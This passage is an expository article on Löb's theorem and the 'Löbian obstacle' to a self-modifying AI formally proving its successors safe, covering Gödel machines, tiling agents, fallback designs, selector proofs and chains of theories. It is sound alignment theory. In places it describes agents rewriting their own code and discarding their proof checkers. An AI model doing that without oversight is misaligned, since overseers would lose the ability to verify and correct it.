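# Bounded versions of Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a more powerful successor

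## Background on provability and agents that build successors

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Since about 2013, researchers in AI safety have applied it to machines that improve themselves. Such a machine, the *parent*, has to decide whether to hand control to a *successor*, a program that it builds or rewrites itself into. If the parent decides by formal proof, the theorem limits how far it can trust what the successor will prove. The original theorem ignores the length of proofs, but any real machine has to stop searching at some point, so researchers have also worked out bounded versions, which count only proofs up to a fixed length. There are arguments that these versions could be a further obstacle for the parent, and others that they could be a tool for approving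 successors.

### Judging a successor without predicting it

A parent agent gains most from a successor that can think further than it can, but for the same reason it cannot check the successor's decisions one by one. For example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, states that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Yet as a chess program improves, its programmers become more confident that it will win, even though they know less about its next move.

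A reader of that entry objected that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's computation by hand and predict every move. This is true, so the principle depends on time being limited, as the reader acknowledged. But a parent that can run its successor's entire computation can do the successor's thinking itself, so it has little to gain by building the successor.

The agent must instead judge the successor by general facts about its design. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) named this kind of reasoning in *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, cannot represent it. In backward induction, the textbook method for planning over many steps, the agent starts at the last step, works out the best action for every possible history, and then moves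 back one step at a time to the present. It has therefore fixed at the outset what it will do in every situation it could meet. Its later versions may have seen more of the world, but they cannot reason any better than the first. Fallenstein and Soares objected to the method because it excludes by assumption the kind of reasoning they wanted to understand, not because it is too slow to run.

The problem of trusting a successor also arises for agents that do not rewrite themselves. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work first appeared, gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for one more minute. The player cannot know what they will think in that minute, but must expect those thoughts to be aimed at winning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes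 ordinary planning in the same way. An agent plans down to some level of detail and trusts its future self with the rest.

Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that act only on formal proof. They thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Proofs also have a practical appeal when the object of study is a program. Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, has recently proposed in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that systems which modify themselves should have to attach a proof to each modification. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust in this setting as the ability to prove that the conclusions of later agents will be true. Vinge's principle then requires that, in the statement the parent proves, the successor's action appear only as a quantified variable, as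 in "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe".

### Three ways to be more powerful

A successor can be more powerful than its parent in at least three ways, and each requires the parent to prove something different. Suppose a parent program controls the floodgate of a dam. Each day it picks an opening a, a whole number from 0 (shut) to 100. It has a numerical model of the river, in which Safe(a) means that the river downstream stays within its banks when the opening is a. The parent reasons in a formal system S. It opens the gate to a only if it has a proof of Safe(a) in S that fits its *proof budget*, the maximum length of proof that it will search for or accept, here 1,000 characters. Otherwise it keeps the gate shut, which it has already proved safe.

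Now let the successor follow the same rule with a budget of 1,000,000 characters. If the successor finds nothing, the gate stays shut and no harm follows. The parent therefore has to deal only with the case where the successor does find a proof. Write □_k φ for the sentence, inside S, that S has a proof of φ at most k characters long. The parent needs

∀a (□_1,000,000 Safe(a) → Safe(a)).

There are only 101 openings, but there are astronomically many texts a million characters long, and the parent lacks the resources to read even one of them.

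A successor with stronger axioms keeps the budget of 1,000 characters but reasons in S + A, where A is some principle that S cannot prove. The parent needs to show that if S + A proves Safe(a) within the budget, then Safe(a) holds. Since the parent cannot prove A, it has to show that adding A never leads to a false sentence of the form Safe(a), whether or not A is true.

More information is the third case. The axioms and the budget stay as they were, but the successor will read a rain gauge that the parent never sees. Safety now depends on the reading r as well as on the opening, and the parent needs

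∀r ∀a (□_1,000 Safe(r, a) → Safe(r, a)).

If the successor could receive only ten possible readings, the parent could check all ten cases, and Vinge's principle would hardly matter. But the parent couldn't check every case if the successor took a reading every minute for a year. This case is closest to the one that *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works out in detail. In that paper, the parent has to prove that, for every observation the successor might make, the successor's choice does at least as well as a default action.

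An actual upgrade would probably mix all three, but the sentences in the example all have the form "if there is a proof of φ, then φ." Without the limits on proof length, and with one such sentence for each φ, they make up the *soundness schema*. Long before the question came up for AI, logicians had settled whether a system can prove its own soundness schema.

### Proofs as numbers

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a machine can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A machine can therefore also decide whether a finite list of sentences is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes at length. Its basic axioms govern zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. PA also includes induction,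 the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that PA's language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

The sentences of PA are about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how they can also describe proofs. His method assigns a number to each symbol, then combines these into a single number for each sentence and for each list of sentences. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. From here on, S can be PA or any system that extends it. The language of PA contains a formula Prf(p, n) that is true exactly when p is the number of a proof in S of the sentence with number n. The notation □φ abbreviates "there is a number p such that Prf(p, the number of φ)", which means that φ is provable in S.

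The statement "S ⊢ φ" is made from outside S and means that S has a proof of φ. It is easy to confuse with □φ, which is a sentence of arithmetic that S may or may not be able to prove. Löb's theorem is about how the two are related.

Two further properties of S matter to a parent. S is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses this inside S. S is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers. No single sentence of S can express soundness, because the language of arithmetic has no formula that picks out exactly its true sentences, as Alfred Tarski showed. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, which has a separate sentence □φ → φ for each φ.

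In his 1955 paper Löb isolated three facts about the box, replacing a more awkward list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for PA:

1. If S proves φ, then S proves that φ is provable. In symbols: if S ⊢ φ, then S ⊢ □φ.
2. S proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. In symbols: S ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
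3. S proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. In symbols: S ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because S can carry out the calculation that checks any particular proof. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding one line gives a proof of ψ. The third holds because S can carry out the reasoning that justifies the first. None of these conditions allows a step from □φ to φ.

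### Löb's theorem

The theorem answers a puzzle that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability, and had shown that a consistent S cannot prove it. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that S ⊢ H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Löb showed that it is, and the reason he found covers far more than H:

**Löb's theorem.** If S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

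The proof also needs the diagonal lemma. For any property that the language of S can express, the lemma gives a sentence D such that S proves D equivalent to "D has this property". The proof needs only this equivalence. The lemma doesn't establish that D refers to itself, though people often describe it that way.

Fix φ and suppose that S ⊢ □φ → φ. Take for L the sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

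1. S ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by condition 1 applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. S ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by condition 2.
4. S ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by condition 2 again.
5. S ⊢ □L → □□L, by condition 3.
6. S ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. S ⊢ □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
8. S ⊢ L, since line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. S ⊢ □L, by condition 1 applied to line 8.
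10. S ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false, and show only that if L is provable then φ is provable. The supposition is used only at line 7, to get from "φ is provable" to "φ". S can then prove L and, from it, φ. The argument also uses conditions 1 and 3 without tracking how much each use lengthens the proofs, which matters once proof length is limited.

Löb's theorem resolves Henkin's question. S proves □H → H, because that is half of the equivalence that defines H, so by the theorem S also proves H, even though H seemed to have no support. The theorem is better known for showing what a system cannot prove.

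When φ is ⊥, the sentence □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the consistency of S. By Löb's theorem, if S proves that it is consistent, then S proves ⊥. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and some readers find this route easier to believe. Suppose S ⊢ □φ → φ. Then S + ¬φ proves ¬φ, and therefore ¬□φ, which means that S has no proof of φ. But S has no proof of φ exactly when S + ¬φ is consistent, so S + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that S already proves φ.

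S can therefore prove an instance □φ → φ of the soundness schema only if it already proves φ. It proves the instance for "2 + 2 = 4", for example, because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and the implication follows at once. But PA cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement of combinatorics, so it also cannot prove that if it had a proof of this theorem, the theorem would be true.

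In the dam example with no limit on proof length, if S proved □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every a from 0 to 100, then by Löb's theorem it would prove Safe(a) for every a, including the openings that flood the valley. Fallenstein and Soares derived the same kind of absurdity in their own model, where the parent would prove that the default action is the worst of all possible choices. A parent that relies on proofs in S therefore cannot approve a successor on the grounds that the successor's proofs in S are trustworthy, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

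Giving the successor stronger axioms does not help. S proves that any proof in S is also a proof in S + A, so a parent reasoning in S that proved the soundness schema for S + A could also prove it for S, and Löb's theorem would apply as before. A parent can, however, trust some successors weaker than itself. PA proves the soundness schema for any system that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, so a parent reasoning in PA could approve a successor limited to such a system.

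A parent might try to rely on the consistency of S instead of its soundness. In general, this is not enough. If S is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove ¬□⊥, so adding □⊥ as an axiom gives a system that is still consistent but proves a falsehood, namely that S is inconsistent. Consistency is enough, however, for claims that a finite calculation can settle. If Safe(a) is such a claim and is false, then S proves its negation, so a proof of Safe(a) would make S inconsistent. A parent at the dam would thus need only the consistency of S, but by Gödel's theorem, a consistent S cannot prove this about itself.

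Some readers of MIRI's work were puzzled by how widely Löb's theorem applies, and Patrick LaVictoire wrote *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) to explain why. His short answer was that the theorem isolates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

### Accepting each proof without vouching for all of them

S cannot prove in general that its own proofs are sound, but it can prove this for any particular one. For each definite number t, S proves the sentence "if t is a proof of φ, then φ". If t is a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem of S and the implication follows. If t is not, a calculation in S shows this, and the implication holds because its first half is false. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, traces the principle to a lecture that Gödel gave in 1938. Similarly, PA proves for each number n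 that n is not a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not prove the single sentence that no number is a proof of 0 = 1.

PA can prove of each ordinary whole number that it is not a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove this for all numbers in a single statement. PA's axioms hold of the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold of larger structures with extra elements greater than every ordinary number. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "is a proof of 0 = 1". It doesn't code a proof that anyone could write down, but PA's quantifiers range over it and the axioms don't exclude it. The box also contains a quantifier over numbers, "there is a number p", while the sentence about t has none.

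A parent agent must decide whether to trust its successor before the successor has produced its proof. If the parent already had the proof, and it were short enough to read, the parent could check it and accept the conclusion.

Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency, despite what Gödel's theorem suggests. He describes an explicit procedure s which, given any number x, outputs a PA proof that x is not a proof of 0 = 1, and he shows that PA proves that s always succeeds. The procedure measures how complex the formulas in x are, takes a definition of truth that works up to that complexity, and shows that every line of x is true by that definition while 0 = 1 is not. Artemov calls this a *selector proof* and concludes that it removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

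Whether a selector proof counts as a consistency proof is a dispute about what Hilbert meant by consistency, but either way it doesn't give the parent what it needs, which is a statement about all the successor's actions at once. A selector proof establishes that each instance has a proof, and concluding that all the instances are true would again require the soundness schema. A parent that has proved "every action my successor takes will be provably safe" has therefore not yet proved that every action will be safe. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), an earlier paper by Artemov, warns that even if PA proves "for every n, F(n) is provable", one needs a further assumption about PA to conclude that PA proves F(0), F(1) and so on. This assumption, 1-consistency, is roughly that PA proves no false claim that some number passes a computable test. The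 explicit procedure s removes the need for it, but only for one n at a time.

As Artemov acknowledges, a trivial procedure also meets the formal definition. It tests whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If x is not, the procedure outputs the calculation that shows this. If x is, the procedure uses the contradiction to derive whatever the definition requires. PA proves that this procedure never fails either, although it would also "succeed" in an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a sound informal argument behind the procedure. That seems a fair requirement for a mathematician, but a parent that only checks formal proofs cannot apply it.

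The method is limited when a successor has stronger axioms. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire observed independently in 2019 that PA cannot give a selector proof of consistency for PA + ¬□⊥, the system that adds PA's consistency as an axiom, or for anything stronger. But *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that PA can give selector proofs of consistency for systems that add certain "slow" consistency statements, which are weaker than the ordinary one, even after many rounds of such additions.

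## The Löbian obstacle in proof-checked self-modification, 2003 to 2014

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can change any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the change is worth making. Researchers at MIRI described the Löbian obstacle ten years later.

The machine starts with two programs running in parallel. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs from stored axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher itself), what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The searcher can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording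 what it has read from the machine's memory, so it cannot add an invalid step.

The searcher also writes candidate replacement programs. For each one it looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a *target theorem*:

(utility if the machine switches to the replacement at time t) > (utility if it does not).

Time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. Once the machine has such a proof, it switches to the replacement, which may then overwrite everything, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

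A machine that does not switch keeps searching and may find a better replacement later. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore accounts for every replacement that the machine might still find. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is globally optimal, in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would find next. He also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine switches as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse.

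Readers asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving that it is useful, taking all later rewrites into account. This correctly describes what a target theorem states, but it also makes the theorem harder to prove. If the replacement has its own proof searcher, its utility depends on what that searcher will prove and what the machine will then do. A proof of the target theorem must therefore establish something about proofs that nobody has found yet. The optimality result doesn't supply this, because it assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber can assume that from outside, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the machine cannot prove it from those axioms.

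Schmidhuber accepted that the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He thought this mattered little, because humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. The Löbian obstacle is a problem for this argument because it blocks rewrites that the machine's designers would accept at once.

### The derivation in "Tiling Agents"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff derived the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft that MIRI released in 2013. Their parent agent has a goal G and takes an action only if it has proved in the formal system S that the action either achieves G or changes nothing that matters. One available action is to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses S.

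Good(a) stands for the sentence "if the successor takes action a, then either G is achieved or nothing that matters changes". The parent reasons as follows.

1. The successor's source code shows that it acts only on proofs. So S proves ∀a (the successor takes a → □Good(a)).
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs ∀a (the successor takes a → Good(a)).
3. The step from line 1 to line 2 requires ∀a (□Good(a) → Good(a)), which is the soundness schema applied to Good.

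By Löb's theorem, S proves line 3 only if it proves Good(a) for every action a, however disastrous. The parent can verify how the successor works and prove that it will do nothing if it finds no proof, but the parent cannot conclude that what the successor proves is true. This holds even though the successor in this derivation is no more powerful than its parent. The two have the same axioms, and the derivation does not assume that the successor has a larger proof budget or extra information.

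In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver retold the derivation as a series of puzzles about a machine M that may act once it has verified some sentence A. Suppose M builds an assistant that proves theorems in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Although M knows exactly how the assistant works, it has learned only that A is provable in S (□A). It must still fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. M has the same problem with its own reasoning. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long to write down.

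Weaver points out that changing the licence so that □A permits whatever A permits settles both cases. But this change does not help if M proves "A or □A", because M may be unable to prove either half separately, even though either would be reason enough to act. M also cannot just delete the boxes from what it proves. PA proves the sentence "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

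### An agent with a fallback

A more detailed version of the obstacle comes from Fallenstein and Soares, whose 2014 model puts expected utility in place of a single goal. The agent makes one observation o and takes one action. It has a *fallback policy*, a default action f(o) for each observation, which might be to do nothing. It also has a *suggester*, a clever program that its designers do not fully trust. Given o, the suggester either fails or returns an action a together with a proof in S that

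EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid the agent takes a, and otherwise it takes f(o). The designers can be confident in this agent without understanding the suggester at all. Either the agent does what the fallback would have done, or it has a proof that its action is at least as good, and the designers believe what S proves.

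Now let a be a rewrite. After it, the agent will make a new observation o′ and act as its successor. The successor has the same design, with its own suggester, a fallback f′, and a system S′ in which it checks proofs. Write c(o′) for the action that it will choose and EU′ for expected utility at that later point. Fallenstein and Soares make three assumptions:

- **The rewrite does what it is supposed to do.** S proves that EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, c(o′)) over the possible observations o′, weighted by their probabilities. A further term covers the chance that something in the environment breaks the agent, so that it no longer observes and acts as designed.
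- **The new fallback is at least as good as the old one.** S proves that if the successor always took f′(o′), the same average would be at least EU(o, f(o)).
- **The successor's system is sound.** For every formula φ, S proves ∀n (□′φ(n) → φ(n)), where □′ stands for provability in S′.

The parent can then prove that the rewrite is acceptable:

1. The successor's source code shows that, for every o′, either c(o′) is the fallback action f′(o′), or S′ proves EU′(o′, c(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).
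2. If S′ proves the inequality, then it holds, by the soundness assumption. If c(o′) is the fallback action, the two sides are equal. So S proves the inequality for every o′.
3. Averaging over o′, S proves that the successor's choices do at least as well as the new fallback.
4. The rewrite assumption identifies the average for the successor's choices with EU(o, a). The fallback assumption puts the average for f′ at or above EU(o, f(o)). So S proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), which is what the suggester has to supply.

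The designers used this same argument to justify the original agent, but here it is carried out inside S. An agent may well be able to establish the assumptions about the rewrite and the fallback, which concern the world. The soundness assumption depends only on the two formal systems. If S′ is S, then a consistent S cannot satisfy it, so an agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite in this way. A system that has its own soundness schema among its axioms is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent using such a system could also justify putting off an important task forever, which they call the procrastination paradox.

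### The same obstacle in Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares then applied their analysis to Schmidhuber's design. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent with a suggester, a verifier, and a fallback of continuing to run as a Gödel machine. The obstacle arises when the machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same system, because it cannot prove that this system is consistent.

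The machine also needs an upper limit on how well its fallback could turn out, because the target theorem must show that switching is better. But it cannot rule out that its own system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including a target theorem for any rewrite. If its future self happened to find such a proof for the best possible policy, it would adopt that policy by accident. The machine therefore cannot prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on as it is. Relaxing the target theorem to "at least as good" does not help much, because the fallback might be perfect, and the machine would then have to prove that the action is perfect too.

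Fallenstein and Soares gave this argument informally, and it has exceptions. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the greatest possible reward comes from repeatedly pressing a lever, while the machine's initial program is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. The axioms limit what any policy could earn, and every moment of waiting means one fewer press, so the machine can prove that it should start pressing without deciding whether its future proofs would be correct. But the replacement only presses a lever, and Schmidhuber notes that in such environments a Gödel machine may delete its proof searcher.

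He also thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. This is harder than it looks, because a faster searcher makes the machine act on its proofs sooner, which is a gain only if acting on them is a good idea. A Gödel machine can therefore prove the value of some rewrites, but it has difficulty with those that keep a proof searcher running, which are the ones that matter for continued self-improvement.

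### Chains of ever weaker systems

The soundness assumption can hold if the successor's system is weaker than the parent's. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a way to arrange this for several generations. Let S₀ be ZFC. Let S₁ be S₀ with the soundness schema for S₀ as additional axioms, let S₂ be S₁ with the schema for S₁, and so on. Each system proves that the one before it is sound. Set theorists can show that all of them are consistent if they assume that a certain very large infinite set exists, a common assumption for proving ZFC itself consistent.

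A parent that reasons in S₇ can approve a successor that reasons in S₆, which can approve one that reasons in S₅, and so on. The seventh rewrite produces an agent that reasons in S₀, which cannot approve a successor by the same argument.

Starting the chain higher only delays its end. In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's papers, and one suggested that agents could simply add such axioms to any finite depth. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that this helps in a sense but does not address the underlying problem. MIRI was studying the lack of self-trust as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, not trying to fix a particular agent. The reviewer's remedy works logically for an agent that will make a known number of rewrites, since its designers can start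 the chain above that number, but it still rules out any successor with axioms as strong as its parent's.

Starting at an infinite level still allows only finitely many rewrites. Logicians extend counting beyond the whole numbers with the *ordinals*. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and far larger ones. Let S_ω contain the axioms of all the systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. It proves each of them sound, so a parent in S_ω can choose a successor in S₁₀₀ or in S₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but only finitely many rewrites remain after that choice. A parent at ω + ω might choose a successor at ω + 5, which after five rewrites reaches ω and must then choose a successor at a finite level. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends because the ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty collection of them has a least member. The number of rewrites may have no fixed limit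 at the outset, but it is always finite.

The agents also lose mathematical ability along the way. One example involves sequences that the logician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, so 4 becomes 2². Replacing each 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing each 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The sequence continues with 60, 83 and 109 and keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it eventually falls to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

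Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. The proof replaces the base with ω at each step. The numbers 4, 26, 41 and 60 then become

- ω^ω,
- ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2,
- ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1,
- ω²·2 + ω·2.

These ordinals decrease even while the numbers grow, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. Goodstein's theorem is therefore true for the same reason that every chain of successors must stop.

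Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove the theorem for each particular starting number, and can even prove that PA has a proof for each one. But it needs its own soundness schema, in the form with ∀n, to conclude that the theorem holds for all of them. Suppose a chain starts with PA as S₀ instead of ZFC. Then a parent in S₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor in S₀ cannot. If a controller's safety depended on such a computation stopping for every input, the parent could approve the controller, but the successor would have to refuse it.

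### Accepting every instance but not the generalisation

PA can prove that every instance of Goodstein's theorem is provable, but it cannot prove the theorem itself. Weaver had already asked how any rational being could be in a position like this in *Predicativity beyond Γ₀*, first posted in 2005. His subject was predicativism, the view that sets have to be built up from below. Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte had argued that a predicativist can establish every ordinal below one called Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself.

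In one version of this account, which goes back to the logician Georg Kreisel, the predicativist climbs through a hierarchy of formal systems. Each system has a label. The predicativist may use a system only after proving that its label stands for an ordinal, and then accepts whatever the system proves. Weaver asked why such a person would not also accept the general statement that, for every label, if it stands for an ordinal, then whatever its system proves is true. Anyone who accepts this statement can prove that Γ₀ is an ordinal. Kreisel had answered that the statement relies on the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver objected that accepting any single system in this way relies on the same concept. By Kreisel's reasoning, he added, one could accept individual steps from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" while rejecting the rule behind them.

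Weaver thought it hard to believe that a rational person could accept every instance of a general statement and fail to see that the statement is true. A proof-based parent, however, is in much the same position when it can accept each of its successor's proofs but cannot prove that they are all sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether someone could at least design a system in which a proof of "for every n, A(n) is provable" always comes with a proof of "for every n, A(n)".

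Weaver showed in 2013 that no consistent system can have the property that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted if it includes PA and a machine can list its axioms. Let A(n) say that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. The system can prove that every instance of A(n) is provable, because either a calculation confirms the instance or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Artemov excludes this trivial procedure from selector proofs. If the system had the property, it would go on to prove that no n is a proof of 0 = 1. This would prove its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent system of this kind by Gödel's theorem.

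The same paper also suggests a reason for stopping short of the generalisation. Weaver calls a sentence *assertible* when someone has a perfect rational justification for asserting it. He does not accept "if A is assertible, then A" as an axiom, because it would imply that all justifications are sound at once, including those that depend on the axiom itself. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) still omits the axiom for this reason. It allows the step only as a rule of inference, so that anyone who has established that A is assertible may then assert A. This rule avoids the circularity, but a parent that has to decide before its successor has proved anything still needs the conditional statement.

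### Two objections

The obstacle arises even if the parent requires only a proof that each proposed change is safe, rather than general trust in its successor. The parent in the derivation already follows this rule, and the obstacle appears when it looks for the proof.

The parent will find a proof for many changes. It can replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one by proving that both always return the same list. It could also limit itself to successors that are easy to analyse, such as programs whose behaviour it can cover with a finite table of states, and check each transition. Engineers routinely verify useful programs by such methods, although no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The Löbian obstacle is separate from this undecidability, because it arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent.

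The objection therefore holds for any change whose effects the parent can trace, but not when the successor will design its own successors by methods the parent does not know. The first agent in a line cannot trace the behaviour of the millionth. It can only argue that each agent builds safe successors because it relies on correct proofs, and Löb's theorem blocks that step. One of the reviewers in 2016 also proposed a modular agent, which would improve certain components as long as they kept some fairly weak properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help, though he did not explain why.

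A more basic objection is that real agents do not reason in first-order logic, the kind of logic that PA and ZFC use. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein agreed that a realistic AI will not find a mathematical proof that its actions lead to good outcomes and will have to reason with probabilities. But she noted that Löb's theorem is one of many results that use self-reference to show what a system cannot do. Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide whether arbitrary programs halt is another. Similar arguments defeat simple forms of probabilistic reasoning, so she thought it unlikely that probabilities alone would solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares later described a system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle but suffered from the procrastination paradox.

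Fallenstein also argued that an AI that rewrites itself billions of times must have a tiny chance of going wrong at each step. For a billion rewrites, a risk below one in 100 billion at each step would give at least a 99% chance that none of them goes wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using martingales, a statistical tool for bounding the total risk over a very long run even when some steps are less safe. Fallenstein accepted that this gives more flexibility, but thought that most steps would still need extreme confidence. Experiments could not provide it, because a young AI cannot simulate what it will do once it has become far more capable. The only method she knew of that could was formally verified proof.

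This argument depends on how the AI changes itself, since an AI that made fewer rewrites or could undo its mistakes would not need such extreme confidence in each change. Later self-improving systems have relied on testing each change. Even in Fallenstein's view, a proof would show only how a program behaves on ideal hardware, and the AI would need probabilistic reasoning to handle faults in the real machine.

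By 2016 Soares had accepted much of the sceptics' case. One reviewer expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only where it helps. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates a method that does not work, the heuristic probably won't work very well either. But he agreed with another reviewer that people will most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would not run into similar problems with self-reference. As evidence, he noted that humans trust themselves most of the time. He thought the remaining disagreement was mostly about how hard it would be to align a system smarter than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research could change which kind of system came first.

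## Workarounds with unlimited proofs and the procrastination paradox, 2012 to 2015

Before Soares made these concessions, MIRI's researchers had spent several years looking for workarounds that kept formal proof. A chain of ever weaker systems allows only finitely many rewrites. Between 2012 and 2015, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and others worked out methods that allow infinitely many, but each method has its own drawback.

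### An endless sequence of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether the numbers in a chain such as S₇, S₆, S₅ could go up instead of down. Take theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each consisting of PA and the soundness schema for the next theory. Write Prov(n, φ) for "Tₙ proves φ". Then Tₙ adds to PA, for each formula φ, the axiom

∀x (Prov(n + 1, φ(x)) → φ(x)).

An agent reasoning in T₀ could approve a successor reasoning in T₁, which could approve one in T₂, without end. Each theory is defined in terms of the next, and there is no last one to start from, so the definition looks circular. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

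Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let W be the sentence "from some point on, every theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Every Tₖ proves W. It proves that Tₖ₊₁ is sound, and therefore consistent. It also proves that Tₖ₊₁ proves the consistency of Tₖ₊₂. If Tₖ₊₂ were inconsistent, a calculation would show it, and Tₖ₊₁ could carry out that calculation and so contradict itself. Tₖ₊₂ is therefore consistent, and by induction so is every later theory.
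2. PA + W proves its own consistency. If W is true, some Tₖ is consistent. This Tₖ contains PA and, by step 1, proves W, so PA + W is consistent too.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + W is therefore inconsistent. T₀ contains PA and proves W, so T₀ is inconsistent, and the same goes for every Tₙ.

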